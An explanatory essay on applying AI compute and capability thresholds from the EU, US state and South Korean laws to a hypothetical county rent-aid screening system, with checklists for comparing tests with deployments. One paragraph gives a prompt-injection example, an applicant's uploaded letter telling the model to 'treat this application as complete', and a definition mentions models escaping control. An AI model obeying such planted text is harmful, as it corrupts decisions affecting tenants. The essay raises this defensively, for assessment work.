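# Applying general AI capability and compute thresholds to specific deployments

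## General thresholds for AI models and the terms used to discuss them

Governments and AI developers use thresholds to decide which AI models need closer attention. A threshold is a fixed value of a measured quantity at which a rule or decision changes. The quantity can be the amount of computation used to train a model, the help a model could give someone who wants to build a weapon, or a score on a standard test. Legislators and developers set thresholds for general models, which can write, summarise, translate and answer questions on almost any subject, before anyone knows where a given model will be used. A hospital, employer or public office may later cite the same thresholds as a reason to think a system is fit for a particular job. Whether that reasoning holds depends on what the threshold measures and which rule or decision its makers attached to it.

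A county housing office in New York State might want a general AI model to read applications for emergency rent aid and flag those that look ineligible. In a memo, the manager gives three reasons for using the model. The developer trained it with about 4 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which is below the threshold in the state's new AI law. The developer also reports that the model is below the developer's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. And the model answered 91 per cent of the questions correctly on a well-known test of general knowledge. All three claims may be true, but whoever signs the memo still has to ask how relevant they are to sorting rent applications.

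### Training compute

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, over a very large number of small steps. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in those steps. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication on numbers that a computer stores with a movable decimal point. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 10²⁶ is ten times 10²⁵ and a thousand times 10²³. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations per second, would need about 116 days to reach 10²⁶. Operations per second measure the speed of hardware, while a compute threshold is a limit on the running total. Even careful writers confuse the two. *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Eichen's legal analysis of the Korean statute, gives the statute's cumulative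 figure as operations "per second".

A compute threshold is a threshold on the number of operations used to train a model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets it at more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training, usually on narrower material), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material change by the developer. It therefore matters whether the 4 × 10²⁵ in the county's memo covers only the original run or also these later changes.

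Even if the figure is complete, it has little to do with the county. The Act's duties fall on a "frontier developer", meaning someone who has trained or begun to train a model above the threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's note on the amended Act, points out that this definition excludes companies that only use, license or host other firms' models, or build applications on them. On that reading, the housing office would have no duties under the Act even if the model were ten times as large. The memo's first ground therefore establishes which documents the developer must publish or file once the Act takes effect in January 2027, but has no bearing on the rent applications. If anything, a low figure is weak evidence against the model, since models trained with more compute tend to be more capable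 and this one has to make sense of badly scanned payslips.

### Capability thresholds and benchmark cutoffs

A capability threshold is a described level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires more safeguards. It is usually written as a sentence describing the ability, such as that a model could give a person with ordinary scientific training real help in making a biological weapon, followed by the protections the developer must have in place before release. Developers write these thresholds themselves. State laws require the largest developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, but leave the content to the companies.

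Those laws direct the thresholds at "catastrophic risk", which New York defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of three types: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A tenant's loss of rent aid because the model misread a date falls far outside this definition. A developer could correctly place its model below every one of its capability thresholds and still know nothing about how the model handles benefit claims.

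The results of the tests behind such a finding also depend on elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do through prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. An evaluator worried about weapons needs to know how well the model could perform when used by determined people, but the housing office needs to know how well it ordinarily performs on the forms the office receives, when used by clerks with twenty minutes of training. Developers also do not always run the full set of tests on each new model. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary text that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, a developer may reduce testing by comparing a new model with a "safe reference model" that has already been assessed.

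The 91 per cent is a benchmark score, meaning a result on a standard set of test items. A benchmark cutoff is a minimum or maximum score set as a condition for use or scrutiny, and the county office has not yet decided what score would have been too low. The score is more relevant to the county's question than the compute figure because it concerns how often the model is right. How relevant it is depends on external validity, the degree to which a test result holds outside the conditions of the test. The general-knowledge questions are neatly typed and have one correct answer each, which may not be true of the county's cases. They also contain no information about the base rate, which is how common the condition to be detected is in the population where a system is used. Here, that is the share of applicants who are ineligible. If that share is small, most of the model's flags can be mistaken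 even if the model is seldom wrong.

### Triggers and clearances

The manager's memo treats all three facts as the same kind of evidence, as if each were a test the model had passed. But the compute threshold is a trigger, meaning that crossing it starts further scrutiny and settles nothing else. The manager has used it as a clearance, that is, to conclude that the system is acceptable for a purpose. A model may satisfy the compute threshold and still be unsuitable for that purpose.

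Lawmakers wrote this point into the statutes. The duties in New York's Act add to those in other law and relieve nobody of any other duty, so the housing office owes its applicants exactly what it owed them before. California's legislature went further when it passed the law that New York later followed. In the statute's findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in an unofficial copy, it warned that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and may need their own legislation. The legislature therefore cannot have meant that models below its threshold are safe, even from the catastrophic harms the law covers.

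Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP may still argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission may designate a model below that figure as posing one. The county's model, at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is below New York's threshold but above the EU's. A colleague in a Dutch municipality with the same model and the same kind of application could rely on the memo's first ground only by citing American law, if at all.

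An office can reasonably clear a system using a threshold set for that purpose. To set one, it tests the system on the office's own past cases, decides which errors it can accept and chooses a minimum result accordingly. The problem arises when someone takes a threshold designed as a trigger and assumes that any model below it is cleared for use.

### Models, systems and deployments

Much of the confusion comes from using "AI" for different things. The model is the trained set of weights. A system is a model together with the software around it, including the instructions it receives, the records it can search, the filters on its output, and the screen that shows the result. A deployment is a model put to use in a particular system, with particular users, tasks, surroundings and safeguards.

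The county could have the model list missing documents for a caseworker who then decides, or it could let the same model's flag trigger a refusal letter. The consequences for tenants are very different, but the memo's three grounds (training compute, capability findings and benchmark score) are identical in both cases, so they can't help anyone choose between them.

In the California, New York and Illinois statutes, to "deploy" a frontier model means to let someone outside the company use it, change it, copy it or build it into other software. Under that definition, the developer deploys the model once, at release, and the county does not deploy anything when it switches on the system in its housing office. The statement "the developer assessed the model before deployment" can therefore be true in the statutory sense even if nobody has examined how the housing office uses the system.

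South Korea's AI Basic Act separates rules for large models from rules for particular uses more clearly than the American laws do. One set of duties applies to developers of very large models, defined partly by compute. Another applies to "high-impact" AI, defined by the area in which a system is used, such as healthcare, hiring or loans, and by whether it could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. Eichen reports that under the ministry's nonbinding guidelines, a system generally falls outside the high-impact category when a person with proper authority substantively reviews its output and makes the final decision, although human review counts for less in some sectors and not at all in others. Under the guidelines, a business that offers a high-impact service should also test the system in its actual deployment environment, beyond the developer's own tests. The category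 may be narrow in practice, since the government believed in January 2026 that no domestic service yet belonged to it, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

The county manager's decision is an example of transfer, which means reusing a threshold or a test result for a deployment other than the ones it was based on. Transfers are often unavoidable, since no office can repeat every test. They are easier to defend with local evidence, meaning data on how a system performs in the deployment in question or in one shown to be like it. The memo contains no local evidence, such as a comparison of the system's output with caseworkers' decisions on a few hundred old applications.

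### Thresholds in law in December 2026

The table lists the general thresholds that governments have enacted, and one that no longer applies. Every figure in FLOP or operations refers to training.

| Where | Value | What it measures | Consequence of crossing it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | More than 10²³ FLOP | Training compute of a model that can generate text, speech, images or video | Indicates a "general-purpose AI model"; the provider owes documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content | Duties apply since August 2025; the figure comes from Commission guidelines |
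| European Union | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Training compute | Presumption of systemic risk; notice to the Commission, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports | Duties apply since August 2025; the figure is in the AI Act |
| California | More than 10²⁶ operations | Training compute, including later modification by the developer | Transparency report at release; incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
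| New York | More than 10²⁶ operations | As in California | Transparency report at release; incident reports within 72 hours | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | More than 10²⁶ operations | As in California | Transparency report at release; incident reports within 72 hours | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| California, New York, Illinois | More than $500 million, in addition to 10²⁶ operations | Gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year | Published safety framework with capability thresholds; summaries of risk assessments; in Illinois also a yearly independent audit | As above, except that the Illinois framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |
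| South Korea | 10²⁶ FLOP, plus two further criteria | Training compute, state-of-the-art technology, and potential for widespread serious impact | Risk management and incident response by the developer | In force since 22 January 2026; fines generally deferred for at least a year |
| United States (federal) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Training compute | Reports to the federal government | Order of 2023, rescinded in January 2025 |

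The three American state laws share definitions as well as a compute threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory template, and the definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* match those of the other two almost word for word. The laws also have a revenue test. A company with revenue of $300 million that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report and report serious incidents, but none of the three laws requires it to publish a safety framework or define capability thresholds. A buyer who asks such a company for its thresholds may therefore find that it lawfully has none.

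South Korea uses the same figure as the United States but applies it differently. A model has to meet all three criteria before the duties apply, so a large model that is no longer state of the art is presumably no longer covered, even though its training compute has not changed. According to the US International Trade Administration's page *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the ministry will generally hold off on investigations and fines for a grace period of at least a year, except where a system causes serious social harm such as loss of life.

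The United States has no federal compute threshold in force for general models. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report on models above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, but the same threshold remains in state law. The Illinois threshold mirrors it, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's note. Trump's own Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 commits the government to work with industry on securing information systems and gives federal agencies 30 and 60 days to strengthen their cybersecurity, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Neither provision depends on a compute threshold. Several bills in Congress would make audits, incident reports or evaluations before release mandatory,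 but Tam notes in *United States*, a lawyer's survey of frontier-AI rules, that none has become law.

The entries in the table could change soon. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported on 2 December that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had attacked a proposed safety cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOP, about a hundredth of the compute of the leading models, as a burden on smaller developers. California's Department of Technology must assess every year, beginning on or before 1 January 2027, whether the legislature should update the definition of a frontier model. A memo that cites a compute threshold should therefore include the date and jurisdiction next to the number.

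## Finding out what a compute threshold was set to do

Legislators chose New York's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's of 10²⁵ FLOP, for reasons that are partly on record. The housing office's memo relies on New York's figure as though it were a finding about the model, but those reasons limit what anyone can conclude from whether a model is above or below either threshold. Legislators reasoned that a model trained with more compute tends to be more capable, that a more capable model could do more harm, through misuse or because more people depend on it, and that a developer whose model could do more harm should have more duties. Nobody can measure the harm before release, so legislators assign duties based on training compute.

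### The evidence for each link

The link from compute to capability has the most evidence behind it. Developers train a language model to predict the next word or word fragment in a text, and researchers measure its errors as loss. Loss falls in a regular way as training compute rises, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites a comparison of 231 language models in which larger training runs had clearly lower loss.

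Ability at actual tasks follows compute less closely. According to Erben and colleagues, compute correlates weakly with average performance across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any one of them. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to solve 80 per cent of GSM8K, a standard set of mathematics problems. Researchers later raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 45 to 68 per cent by fine-tuning it on synthetic data, which is text produced by another model. The extra training took about 2 per cent of the compute already spent on the model. A housing office is interested in one task, so the chain of reasoning from compute stops applying to its deployment at this link, which is the best supported. A compute figure might help the office guess a model's average ability, but the model could be much better or worse than that at reading rent applications.

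The link between capability and harm is supported more by argument than by measurement. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives two reasons for it. Many abilities, such as hacking, have both harmless and harmful uses. People also use more capable models more widely and rely on them more, so failures and biased output can do more harm. This wider use and reliance is the only part of the argument from compute to harm that involves deployment, and it is treated as a single expected total across all users.

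Even proponents of compute thresholds make modest claims about how well compute tracks risk. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm. Erben and colleagues consider the relationship between capability and systemic risk poorly understood. They argue that it also changes over time, because an ability becomes less dangerous once others have built defences against it. In a single office, a weaker model may even pose more risk, because it misreads more payslips.

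The link from possible harm to duties is a decision about who should carry the burden, so no experiment could establish it. Legislators chose the developer, who bears the EU's systemic-risk duties. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the Code of Practice that covers these duties, and according to its recitals it concerns providers of models with systemic risk and not AI systems. Those providers should still consider, as far as they can foresee it, the software that customers may build the model into. A developer might therefore anticipate that public offices will use its model to process applications, but it would be looking for systemic risk and would not have seen the county's forms.

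The law has to work this way if it is to act early, because regulators who examine a model before anyone has built a system with it cannot take into account the people that system will affect. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, a legal commentary, compares a model with systemic risk to a powerful jet engine that manufacturers can put into many kinds of aircraft. A "high-risk" system, which the AI Act defines by its use, is more like a finished supersonic plane.

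### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler wrote while President Biden's executive order was still in force, so their account of American law is out of date, but their argument for using compute did not depend on the order. They listed six merits, which the later European study condensed to four: compute tracks capability, regulators can know it before release, outsiders can check it, and it rises with cost. Lennart Heim is an author of both papers, so the agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

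The claim about measurement before release holds up well. A developer can estimate training compute from two numbers that it settles before training begins. One is N, the number of parameters active at each step, and the other is D, the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data. Running one token through the model takes about 2N operations, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N more. The total is therefore

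C ≈ 6 × N × D

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed achieved, which for language models is usually 20 to 60 per cent. Meta used 16,384 chips with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second each. At 40 per cent of peak speed, they would need 67 days to reach 3.8 × 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 estimates.

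That is close enough for a cutoff set in powers of ten. A compute figure cannot contain information about a deployment because every term in the formulas is fixed before the county installs anything.

There is less agreement about which compute belongs in the total. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the main training run, because scaling laws describe that run and downstream developers repeatedly fine-tune the same model. A recital of the AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, but would leave out synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models. Two developers could therefore honestly report different totals for very similar models, and neither total would include the compute a model uses to answer questions. The EU also has a one-third rule for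 people who modify an existing model, so a memo should name the rule it relies on as well as the number.

Outside checks work less well than the proponents' list implies. Regulators could compare a developer's two estimates, or ask cloud companies for usage records. Erben and colleagues concede that comparing estimates would not expose deliberate fraud, and that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, publishes compute estimates for models whose developers disclose little. It has identified 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP but rates only nine of those estimates as high-precision. It inferred compute for many of the others from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with an interval that extended to 5.

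If the developer supplied the county memo's figure of 4 × 10²⁵, the model is probably below New York's threshold, as the memo claims. If the manager took the figure from an outside estimate that was too low by a factor of 5, the true total would be 2 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold.

Developers pay for chips and the time they run, so more compute costs more and a high threshold exempts small firms. Erben and colleagues equate 10²⁵ FLOP with a training cost of roughly $7 million. Each year, the same money buys about 1.35 times as much compute as the year before, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies.

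Given these merits, Heim and Koessler concluded that regulators should use compute as an initial filter to pick out models for a closer look. More precise measures, such as capability tests, should then determine which safeguards each model needs. Regulators could require some precautions at the compute threshold itself, as long as they could lift any that proved unnecessary. Heim and Koessler thought that most requirements in a full system of AI regulation should not depend on compute at all. Erben and colleagues recommend using the filter to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

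### How many models the numbers select

The EU threshold seems to have targeted the best existing models, and the American one models that developers had yet to build. Erben and colleagues think the EU's legislators probably chose 10²⁵ FLOP to cover models as capable as the most advanced ones at the time of drafting. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. President Biden's order of October 2023 used 10²⁶ operations, a figure that US states later adopted. No model known at the time of the order had reached it. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) lists xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, as the first in Epoch AI's data to do so.

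The chairs who drafted the European safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the systemic-risk obligations, according to their statement published with it in July 2025. The European Commission likewise describes the chapter as relevant to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models".

Epoch AI's list, whose newest entries date from mid-2025, has 33 models from a dozen developers. The number of developers is within the chairs' range, even before leaving out those that don't sell in Europe. But 33 models is well above the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues expected, and Epoch AI could not rule out another 22. The list also counts each base model only once, however many fine-tuned versions exist.

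The number has almost certainly grown since. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fifty times the EU's threshold, and that compute for frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers the EU threshold up to 2028. Epoch AI's projections use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and include only "notable" models, such as state-of-the-art or highly cited ones.

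| Threshold | Date | Models above it | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Mid-2025 | 33, and possibly 22 more | Count from estimates, Epoch AI |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 | Forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Start of 2027 | About 30 (10 to 80 in other scenarios) | Projection, Epoch AI |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2030 | 235 (61 to 528 in other scenarios) | Projection, Epoch AI |

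The forecasts are rough. The European study projected between 25 and 2,007 models above 10²⁵ FLOP from August 2025 to August 2026, a range too wide to be much help to a regulator deciding how many staff to hire. But all the forecasts show the number rising, which leaves a regulator to choose what the threshold is for.

Erben and colleagues describe two possible aims for a compute threshold. A regulator may want to see the most advanced models first, to learn what is coming, in which case the threshold has to rise as training runs grow. Or it may want to cover every model that has reached a particular level of ability, in which case the threshold has to fall, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Erben and colleagues favour the first aim and recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶, because the current one would cover too many models for regulators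 to evaluate properly, including some older models that probably do not pose systemic risks.

This choice matters to anyone who later cites the threshold. If regulators adopted the recommendation, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch AI places at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, would drop below the line even though their abilities hadn't changed. When a threshold is set to pick out the leading models, a model below it is one that others have overtaken, and it may have been among the best in the world a year or two earlier.

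The Commission has not yet settled the matter, though the AI Act says it should update the threshold as technology develops. The chairs of the safety chapter warned in 2025 that 10²⁵ might soon fail to single out the most advanced models. They suggested that the Commission could change the number, give developers a fast way to contest the presumption of systemic risk, explore thresholds based on something other than compute, or announce that it will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most capable models. The European study advised reviewing the number twice a year, but it does not represent the Commission's position.

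In December 2026 the threshold in force is still 10²⁵ FLOP, and crossing it now has more serious consequences. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Soares (2026) explained shortly beforehand in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A developer with a model at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore has enforceable duties, although the Commission's own advisers wanted to raise the threshold above that level.

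### Objections to compute as a measure of risk

The best-known critique is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, a 2024 paper by the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker. She argued that the relationship between compute and capability is increasingly unpredictable, with smaller models often outperforming larger ones, and that neither 10²⁵ nor 10²⁶ has a clear scientific justification. She also objected that the rules leave technical details of measurement open, that training compute doesn't reflect factors such as data quality, and that a fixed number soon becomes obsolete.

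Erben and colleagues answer each of these points, with mixed success. On small but capable models, they point to the Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold, so the threshold doesn't have to cover every case. This is a good answer for a regulator. It is also an admission, like the findings in California's statute, that some models below the threshold may be dangerous.

In response to the objection that thresholds are arbitrary, they agree that regulators should explain their reasoning, and they justify a threshold as a way to select the top models. That supports setting it roughly where 10 or 20 models remain above it. It doesn't identify an amount of compute at which harm begins, and Hooker's complaint still applies to anyone who reads the threshold that way. To address obsolescence, they propose that a dedicated body assess thresholds continuously. This would work if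 the body acted, but the EU's threshold has so far stayed the same while training runs have grown.

Heim and Koessler had already replied to Hooker in more general terms. They accepted that she raised relevant challenges, but thought she had misjudged what compute thresholds are meant to do. A fair number of errors is acceptable in a filter that only selects which models regulators examine, since the developer of a harmless model above the line just has to do some paperwork, and a regulator can still designate a dangerous model below it.

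A report on frontier AI policy that California's governor commissioned, published in June 2025, took a similar view of thresholds. It described them as imperfect but necessary, and advised lawmakers to decide on the outcome they wanted before designing a threshold to achieve it. It also recommended that lawmakers be able to replace the metric as well as the number, and mentioned a model's number of users as an alternative to compute. The advice is useful to the county manager too, because a threshold designed for one outcome may be a poor guide to another.

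Other critics argue that the risk comes from the deployment, and cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Over many years the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay childcare benefits, which drove many into serious debt. From 2013 it also used a model that scored applications for risk, partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

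The scoring model was tiny compared with a modern language model and would have fallen far below every compute threshold in force today. The harm came from what officials used the scores for, the information they fed in and the rules they then applied to families. The critics conclude that compute is the wrong thing for regulators to concentrate on.

The Dutch case is a weaker argument against having compute thresholds at all than it first appears. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that some models trained with little compute could present significant risks, and expect other regulation to deal with part of the problem. The AI Act contains such regulation. Access to essential services is one of its high-risk areas, and according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines of 2026 use a system's intended purpose to decide whether it belongs there. These rules do not depend on the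 size of the model. They were supposed to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027, so for now the filter for large models is enforceable and the rules for uses like the Dutch one are not.

The case is a very strong argument against the county's memo. A public office used software to pick out suspicious applications for financial help, which is close to what the housing office has in mind. By the memo's reasoning, the Dutch authority could have recorded that its model was many orders of magnitude below every threshold and concluded that there was little to worry about. Critics and proponents of compute thresholds disagree about how much attention regulators should give to the largest models, but neither side's arguments support that conclusion.

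### The mistake in a written justification

People rarely write that small models are safe. The error usually appears as a quick step from a fact about the law to a conclusion about the use, in wording such as this:

> The developer trained the model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations. This is below the state's threshold for high-risk AI, so we consider the use low-risk.

The first sentence may be accurate, but the second contains two mistakes. New York's Act uses a compute figure in its definition of a frontier model and has no threshold for "high-risk AI". The manager has replaced the Act's term with one that sounds as if it covers the office's plans. The second mistake is the inference that follows "so". It would be justified only if models trained with less compute were unlikely to harm people who apply for rent aid, and none of the people who proposed or defended compute thresholds has claimed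 that.

A more careful writer may produce a version that is harder to fault:

> The model is outside the scope of frontier AI legislation. No further assessment is required.

Both sentences are true if the second refers only to that legislation. But a reader will probably take the second sentence to mean that the office has no reason to assess the system at all. Civil rights law, benefits law and ordinary good administration may all give the office a reason to do so.

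The Dutch municipality with the same model might make the opposite mistake, because 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the European threshold. An official might write in its memo that the developer has "already assessed the model under EU law", although that assessment concerns systemic risks. An official could also reject the model as too dangerous for the work because of the high figure. That would be no more justified, since the presumption of systemic risk only triggers scrutiny of the developer.

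A reviewer can find all of these mistakes by imagining that the regulator changes the threshold. If the Commission accepted the recommendation and raised its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, the municipality's model would fall below it, but the applications, the staff and the model's errors would stay the same. Any conclusion in the memo that would change with the threshold depends on how many models the Commission has the capacity to examine, and the memo should not present it as a conclusion about safety.

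Tracing a threshold back to its purpose takes a little more work, but most of the material is public. The reviewer needs to find the legal text that sets the threshold, the duty that crossing it triggers and who owes that duty. Any statement by the drafters about which models they had in mind also helps. For 10²⁵ FLOP, the chairs' statement and the study for the Joint Research Centre provide much of this, and they show that the threshold was aimed at a small group of leading developers. The reviewer should also find out who calculated the model's compute and what they included, since a different count could move a model near the threshold to the other side.

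After those checks, the manager could replace the original passage with something like this:

> The developer reports training compute of 4 × 10²⁵ operations, including fine-tuning. This is below the 10²⁶ threshold in New York's definition of a frontier model, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. We draw no conclusion from this comparison about the model's accuracy or fairness in screening rent applications.

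The new passage is less reassuring than the old one, and the memo now clearly lacks a reason for using the model. The manager has to look for one in evidence about the model's work on rent applications.

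## Comparing the deployment with the conditions behind the threshold

Some of the evidence the county manager needs may already exist. The developer tested the model before releasing it, and a software supplier may have run its own tests. Each test was run with a particular set of tools, a particular budget and particular people writing the instructions. Before relying on a result, an assessor has to describe the test and the deployment in the same terms and see where they differ. Some differences change how often the model succeeds at the task, while others change only how much harm a failure does.

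### What the EU's Code of Practice lists

Appendix 1.3.3 in the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice offers a ready-made list for such a description. It lists thirteen "affordances" and other factors that can be sources of systemic risk. An affordance is something a model's set-up makes possible, such as searching the web. The factors include access to tools, computing power and physical systems, how easily the model runs at high volume, how the developer releases it, the level of human oversight and the number of users. They also include the vulnerability of the social or ecological environment the model may affect, and inappropriate use, such as in applications that do not match the model's capabilities.

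The county isn't required to follow the list, but an assessor can draw questions from it because tools, users and oversight also matter to a rent-aid system. The assessor has to add questions about further training and the number of attempts a user can make, since the list has no separate entries for them.

Under Appendix 3.2, a developer's elicitation tests must at least match the ability of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. If the scenario involves a well-funded criminal group, the testers need that group's tools and patience. The tests must also at least match the expected use context, for example by giving the model equivalent software and tool access. The developer works out that context from the products it plans or is considering, and from existing products built on similar models if it knows of them and can't rule out a similar use.

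The county's clerks have little in common with the criminal group, so a test that matches the expected use context suits the county better, but only if the developer expected something like a housing office. The Code's glossary suggests that developers can show external validity by documenting the test environment and how it differs from the real-world context. The manager can ask for that documentation. If the developer has none, the manager should record that nobody knows how closely the test resembles the deployment.

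### A checklist for the comparison

In this table, "success" means success at whatever task the test measured, whether harmful or useful.

| Difference | Which way it can move the result | How an assessor would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and surrounding software | Better tools usually raise success; badly built software lowers it | List every function and data source the system can use and compare the list with the test report |
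| Compute at the time of use | A bigger budget raises success on long tasks where the model can check its work, and may do little elsewhere | Compare token limits, time limits and reasoning settings |
| Number of attempts | More attempts raise the chance of at least one success, and of at least one error | Look for automatic retries; ask whether the score is for one attempt or the best of several |
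| Further training | Up or down; it can also weaken safeguards | Compare the exact model version in the contract with the tested one |
| Who has access | Skilled or hostile users get more out of a model, and untrained ones less | List everyone who can type instructions or supply documents |
| Human oversight | The model's output stays the same; a reviewer who catches errors reduces the harm | Count how often reviewers overrule the system; plant known errors |
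| Scale | The success rate stays the same, but rare failures begin to occur | Compare the number of test cases with the number expected in a year |
| Surroundings | The same error does more damage where people depend on the outcome | Find out what follows a wrong output and how quickly someone can reverse it |

Several rows are likely to apply to the housing office at once. Its system would pass scanned payslips through text-recognition software, which would lower accuracy compared with the developer's test result if the developer tested on clean text. A connection to the state's wage records would raise accuracy. Nobody can calculate the combined effect on paper, but the assessor can at least see that the test result might be too high or too low.

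The first step in the row on further training is to check which version of the model is in use, because one name often covers several versions with different tools and safeguards. Erben and colleagues warn that the model a developer evaluated may not match the one in use. Changes to the model itself may also mean that an earlier assessment no longer holds.

The access row may need to cover people without a login. Even if only thirty clerks have a login, every applicant supplies text that the model reads. An applicant could write "treat this application as complete" in an uploaded letter, and the model might follow that instruction. If the developer tested the model only on trusted documents, the office can learn little about this risk from the result.

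Oversight is easy to overstate in a memo. A clerk who reviews sixty flags an hour and accepts all of them adds nothing to the model's accuracy. The assessor can test for this by adding a few old cases with known answers to the clerk's queue and counting how many wrong flags the clerk catches.

Suppose the system makes a serious mistake, such as mixing up two tenants' files, once in 2,000 applications. A test on 300 applications would miss it about 86 per cent of the time, but an office with 12,000 applications a year should expect six such mistakes. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to predict failures of this kind by extrapolating from the test queries most likely to cause them. The method accounts for a larger number of queries but not for a different kind of query, so the paper suggests building the test set from past use or a small trial.

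The last row concerns surroundings, which the test result does not help assess. An error rate that is acceptable for an applicant with savings may be unacceptable for a tenant with an eviction hearing next week, because a wrong flag may be a nuisance to the applicant but could cause the tenant to lose their home.

### Compute at the time of use

A model also uses computation each time it answers. Researchers call this inference compute or test-time compute, and usually measure it in tokens. It used to vary little between answers, but many newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and agents (systems that let a model take a series of actions with tools) can work on one task for hours. Either the developer or the customer can limit how much inference compute the model uses, and customers often pay for a higher limit.

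A threshold on training compute cannot register any of this, because the developer finishes counting before the customer chooses a setting. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gave a rule of thumb for the size of the gap, in which an order of magnitude means a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

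Pre-training is the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. The county's model, trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would need about four times the usual inference compute to perform like a model at New York's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it would still be legally below the threshold.

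The 0.7 is a rough average from work on the trade-off between training and inference compute, and Ord warned against relying on it too heavily. Results from reasoning models give some support for the general size of the effect. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that these models did as well on certain science and mathematics benchmarks as ordinary models of similar scale with ten times the training compute.

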